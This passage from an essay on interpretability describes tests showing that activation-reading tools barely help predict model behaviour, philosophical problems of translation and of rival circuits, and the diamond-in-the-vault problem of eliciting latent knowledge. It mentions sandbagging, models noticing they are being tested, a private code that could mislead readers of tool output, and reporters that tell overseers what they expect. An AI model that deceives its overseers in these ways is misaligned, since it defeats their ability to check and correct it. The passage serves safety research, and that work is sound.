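Their work also bears on what reconstruction measures, although they did not test NLAs. They trained a second version of the editing network to match activations, as an NLA's reconstructor does. This version brought the activations closer to their targets than the version trained on next-token probabilities did, but it was worse at matching the target behaviour. For the DeepSeek model, it closed 20.4% of the gap in next-token probabilities, compared with 47.8% for the other version. For Gemma, it widened the gap.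 Two activations can therefore be numerically close and still differ in ways that affect what the model does next.

### Three tools on everyday behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether activation-reading tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted in a model. They used CHIVE, the system that had traced Gemma's coding error to the names "max" and "min". A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim that a specific edit to the prompt would change a specific behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The predictor should be more accurate with a tool that reveals what drove the behaviour.

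These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B:

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3 8B, and with more tool calls or more tokens per call. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on the prompts and settings, but this didn't help.

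The predictors did use the tools. In one case, a user pasted in code recovered from a compiled program, and Gemma wrongly explained one expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. It dropped that explanation because the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation and never mentioned recovered code. The change was correct, since Gemma made the same mistake when given the expression alone.

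In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of him by itself and that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions led the predictor to an explanation that fit the subject of the conversation but was unrelated to the cause of the behaviour.

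To find out why the tools didn't help, Karvonen and colleagues searched the NLA's output on 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. They found an explicit statement that the edited factor caused the behaviour for only 3 claims (0.6%). Reading every token, instead of only those the predictor had picked, raised this to just 1.2%. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the factor and the behaviour, but the predictor had to work out whether they were connected.

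Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but combining them with the transcript-only predictions improved the AUROC by just 0.001. The predictor could apparently get the same information from the transcript. This is what one would expect if the NLA mostly reconstructs the context, though it doesn't rule out that the NLA also recovers some reasoning that doesn't help with this task.

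The test only covers behaviours whose cause can be found by editing the prompt, so anyone with access to the model could get the answer without a tool. Tools matter most when editing the prompt can't reveal the cause, for example when an overseer wants to know whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed what a model did. The predictors also couldn't edit activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. Nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

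### Why auditing games came out differently

Similar tools had helped auditors find secrets and hidden habits that researchers had trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the location of the cause. A secret word such as "moon" appears in the activations but nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can find it by looking for anything that doesn't belong. The default setting "xqc" was already in the prompt, along with hundreds of other details, so it did not stand out.

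Denamganaï's analysis helps explain why this matters. An activation depends only on the text so far and the model's weights, so any information it adds to the transcript must come from the weights. A secret learned in training is an ideal case, because an outsider can't guess it. How a model reacts to misleading names also depends on its weights, but Opus 4.8 can often predict that reaction from its general knowledge of language models.

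Supporters of these tools often say their purpose is to suggest explanations, which researchers then confirm in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues tested this use on four cases from the original NLA paper, including the replies in Russian and the rigged calculator. They described each behaviour without its cause to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. In every case, the cause that the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 guessed the faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts.

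The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Even so, plausible causes seem easy to list without reading activations, and it is harder to find out which one is right. An NLA may be more useful for scanning thousands of transcripts for something nobody has noticed yet, a use that CHIVE's test doesn't measure.

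## Whether there is one correct account to extract

Anyone who tries to read a model's monologue assumes that the model contains a definite set of reasons and that sentences can state them. If this assumption is wrong, even a perfect tool would have nothing definite to report. There may be no fact about which sentence correctly translates an internal state, or several accounts may fit the same model equally well. Even if exactly one account is true, a tool trained to give it may learn to give a different one.

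### Rival translations

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "gavagai", and the translator writes down "rabbit". The speaker then accepts the word whenever there is a rabbit and rejects it when there is an owl. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, "gavagai" could just as well mean "undetached rabbit part", because every rabbit has parts. The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer would help only if she already knew that the speaker's phrase for "is the same as" doesn't mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

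Quine concluded that no translation is the correct one. His argument has three premises:

1. Speakers' behaviour is the only evidence for a translation.
2. Incompatible translations can fit all the behaviour there could ever be.
3. If the physical facts don't settle which translation is right, there is no fact about it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has an extra problem, because two translators can agree on a whole theory of nature, which fixes the facts about trees, and still translate the same speaker differently.

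Davidson accepted that there are always rival interpretations but denied that this makes meaning unreal. We can take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome if we also take "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Every sentence then stays true or false as before. Davidson compared this to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Denamganaï's proof that an NLA could use a private code has the same structure, since the reconstructor undoes whatever swap the verbalizer makes. A private code is more harmful than a second temperature scale, though, because the person reading the description doesn't know how to convert it.

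Another of Davidson's examples, in which someone calls emeralds "blue", matters more to an overseer. She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thought that no fact determines which. Similarly, the same behaviour can fit different combinations of goals and beliefs. A chess program that makes a losing move may have aimed to win and misjudged the position, or aimed to lose and judged it correctly, and someone who suspects sandbagging needs to know which.

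### Beliefs and goals in activations

The first premise of Quine's argument fails for models, because a researcher who has a model's weights isn't limited to its behaviour. In 1974, David Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets the same task for AI, which is to work out a system's propositional attitudes (states such as believing or wanting that something is the case). The researcher is given the system's structure, weights, activations and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers also allows looser versions of these states, in the sense in which a thermostat has a goal.

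The ideal result would be what Chalmers calls a thought log. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active features is much less informative. Features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model represents that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. A model that represents a certain group being refused loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

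Inferring a model's attitudes from the numbers inside it requires a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. Many philosophical theories rely on information, use or both. Under information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, which is the idea behind probes. Under use principles, what a state represents depends on what it leads the system to do, which is what steering tests. Chalmers writes that information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use theories "often leave many indeterminacies". The two kinds of principle can also give different answers. For example, if a direction in a model's activations correlates with exam-like text, but adding it makes the model more cautious, it might represent exams according to information and danger according to use.

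When both kinds of evidence agree, they can rule out many rival translations. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello, where a probe could tell from the activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. When researchers changed the activations from the black pattern to the white one, the network's moves became more suitable for a board with a white piece there. A rival translation would have to fit both results. The trick with Rome would still work, but an overseer has little reason to care about it because it never changes a prediction.

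Telling a belief from a goal is harder. Chalmers points out that probing applies to belief-like states and that it isn't obvious how to extend it to goals. A model may also have no settled belief. Chalmers suggests treating a model whose answer changes with the wording of a question like a person who neither quite believes something nor quite disbelieves it. Access to the activations answers much of Quine's argument, but it doesn't guarantee a definite entry for every line of a thought log.

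### Too many explanations of a tiny network

Even complete knowledge of a network may not lead to a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute XOR, which means outputting 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second is 1 without the first. Both methods give the right answer for all four possible inputs, so we can't tell from the outputs which one the network uses.

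The team used the two standard methods for looking inside a network. They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the task on their own, and then worked out which logical operation each neuron in a circuit could be performing. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons whose states match its steps. The match has to hold even when someone replaces a step's value with its value from another input. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

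These rival readings arise partly because neurons produce a range of numbers, while logical operations produce only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when one of them is, and 2 when both are. Someone who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron checks whether at least one input is 1, and someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it checks whether both are. The operations in a circuit have to fit together, which rules out some readings but usually leaves many.

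In these experiments, the problem grew with the size of the network. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to do several logical operations at once reduced the number, but it didn't clearly fall any further after four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that all of these networks are very unlike a language model.

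### Different circuits, perhaps the same computation

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The researchers found one small set of connections that could do this alone, then searched for another while penalising overlap with the first. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet the model completed every sentence correctly using either set with all other connections switched off.

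Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are real and causally relevant, but that nobody should call any one of them *the* mechanism. Their test shows what a set of connections can do alone, which may differ from what it does in the intact model. When they switched off only the first set, accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections were still on. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second set works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

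Circuits in different parts of a model can also compute the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five small models that had to repeat a sequence of tokens. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections that appeared in only one kind of circuit generally helped with the other tokens too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The researchers then trained small models that did use two methods, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. Their tests detected this difference, so they would probably have detected a large difference in the main experiment too.

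This is a good reply to the worry about multiple circuits, since an overseer usually wants to know what a model computed, not which connections it used. But the reply may not apply everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

A causal test on a group of neurons does not always show what they contribute. Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from a Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each of several 12-neuron groups in smaller models. On riddles of this kind, replacing a group's activations with those from a simpler question usually changed the model's answer to the answer to that question, which was "Simba" in this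 case. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group did this, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do it alone. Both subsets might support the same description of how the model solves the riddle.

In another, more worrying experiment, Yavuz switched off 12 neurons in a small model, which reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Switching off random neurons did almost nothing, and the effect carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the activations they had on questions about other capitals, the answers hardly changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question. Someone who had studied only a question about France might have called them the "Paris neurons", and that label would have passed the usual checks despite being wrong.

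Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to tell whether two models work alike without first saying how either of them works. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To test this, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a variant's activations are closer to its own source or to the other model. In n rounds there are 2n comparisons. If s of them favour the variant's own source, the score is

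1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is near 1 if the models work alike, because each variant is then about equally likely to be closer to either model, and 0 if the variants are always closer to their own source. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of models, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. It can therefore be fairly clear whether two models use the same method, even when there are many ways to describe that method. But researchers have to know which parts don't matter to make the variants, and Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had already found.

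### The diamond in the vault

Suppose a model does contain definite knowledge that sentences can express. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report it. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond by operating the complicated machinery of a vault. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then looks for actions whose predicted footage people would like.

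Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture of it, so the predicted footage would look fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. The owner therefore adds a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the right answers only for cases they understand, so the owner trains the reporter on those.

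Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would perform perfectly in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For instance, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator would find the diamond's position and determine which of these descriptions fits. The human simulator instead works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe.

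| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera clumsily | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera undetectably | No | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first three rows, on which both reporters give the same answers. The owner needs the reporter for cases like the last one. Adding such cases to the data would favour the human simulator, because the person labelling the footage would write "yes". Ordinary labelling mistakes also favour it. If people mislabelled 10 of 1,000 training cases, the direct translator would match 990 of the labels and the human simulator all 1,000.

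Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this. They call an answer y to a question about Y honest if the AI itself considers no other answer more probable:

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other answer y′

Here o is what the AI observes, and the probabilities come from its own model of the world. An evaluator, by contrast, rewards the answer it finds most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, any AI that always earns the highest possible reward simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided the method does not favour some equally capable AIs over others.

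Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening, but they see no guarantee that it would. Developers could also try to make translation more likely. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a model during training how good its oversight is, then asks it at deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model extrapolates correctly to an evaluator better than any it had in training. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* has a narrower aim, to separate cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from those where it predicts only that the diamond will appear to stay.

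Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to provide feedback in training, which their theorem doesn't rule out. But many of those tools are also trained. For example, developers train activation oracles on questions with known answers, so an oracle could learn to give the answers a well-informed person would expect.

The theorem also assumes that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues say it is unclear what an honest answer would be if a question had no counterpart in the AI's model. This is Quine's problem again, and it seems unlikely to arise for a diamond's location, but it might for a question such as whether a model "wanted" to deceive someone.

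### An account that is good enough for a purpose

One response is to stop looking for the one true account. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to help people predict a network's behaviour, control it or make decisions. Quine similarly thought that "rabbit" was the sensible choice in everyday translation because it makes conversation easier. Chalmers also thinks that several explanations of one action can each be useful.

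For many purposes, it is enough to know what changes a model's behaviour. A programmer who knows that renaming two inputs stops Gemma from misreading a function can fix the problem without deciding what Gemma believed about them. Tests of counterfactual simulatability similarly measure how well an explanation helps predict what a model would do with other inputs.

Taking the pragmatic view means giving up any assurance about situations unlike the ones people have tested. "It tells me whether the diamond is there" and "it tells me what I would believe" are equally good descriptions of a reporter in every case the owner can check. Davidson's comparison with temperature doesn't help here, because Fahrenheit and Celsius readings always agree once converted, while these two descriptions lead to opposite predictions when a thief is skilled enough to fool the owner.

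Accounts can also fail in new situations without any tampering. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits on different versions of the same task, for example with active or passive sentences. A circuit found on one version also accounted for the model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the pairs it tested. In one Qwen model, circuits for tracking items at different positions in the text overlapped less, and transferred less well, the further apart the positions were. Makou's circuits, by contrast, transferred well between rare and common tokens. An explanation that holds under one kind of change may therefore fail under another, so anyone who calls an explanation good enough should specify for which situations as well as for what purpose.

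If two explanations fit everything so far, a researcher can look for an input on which they predict different behaviour, then run the model on it. The vault's owner could do this by staging a break-in with an undetectable method that only the owner knows about. A reporter that then answered "yes" would not be a direct translator. One that answered "no" might be a direct translator, or it might be simulating someone who knows as much as the owner. Such a simulator would still be wrong about a theft that the owner could never have devised.
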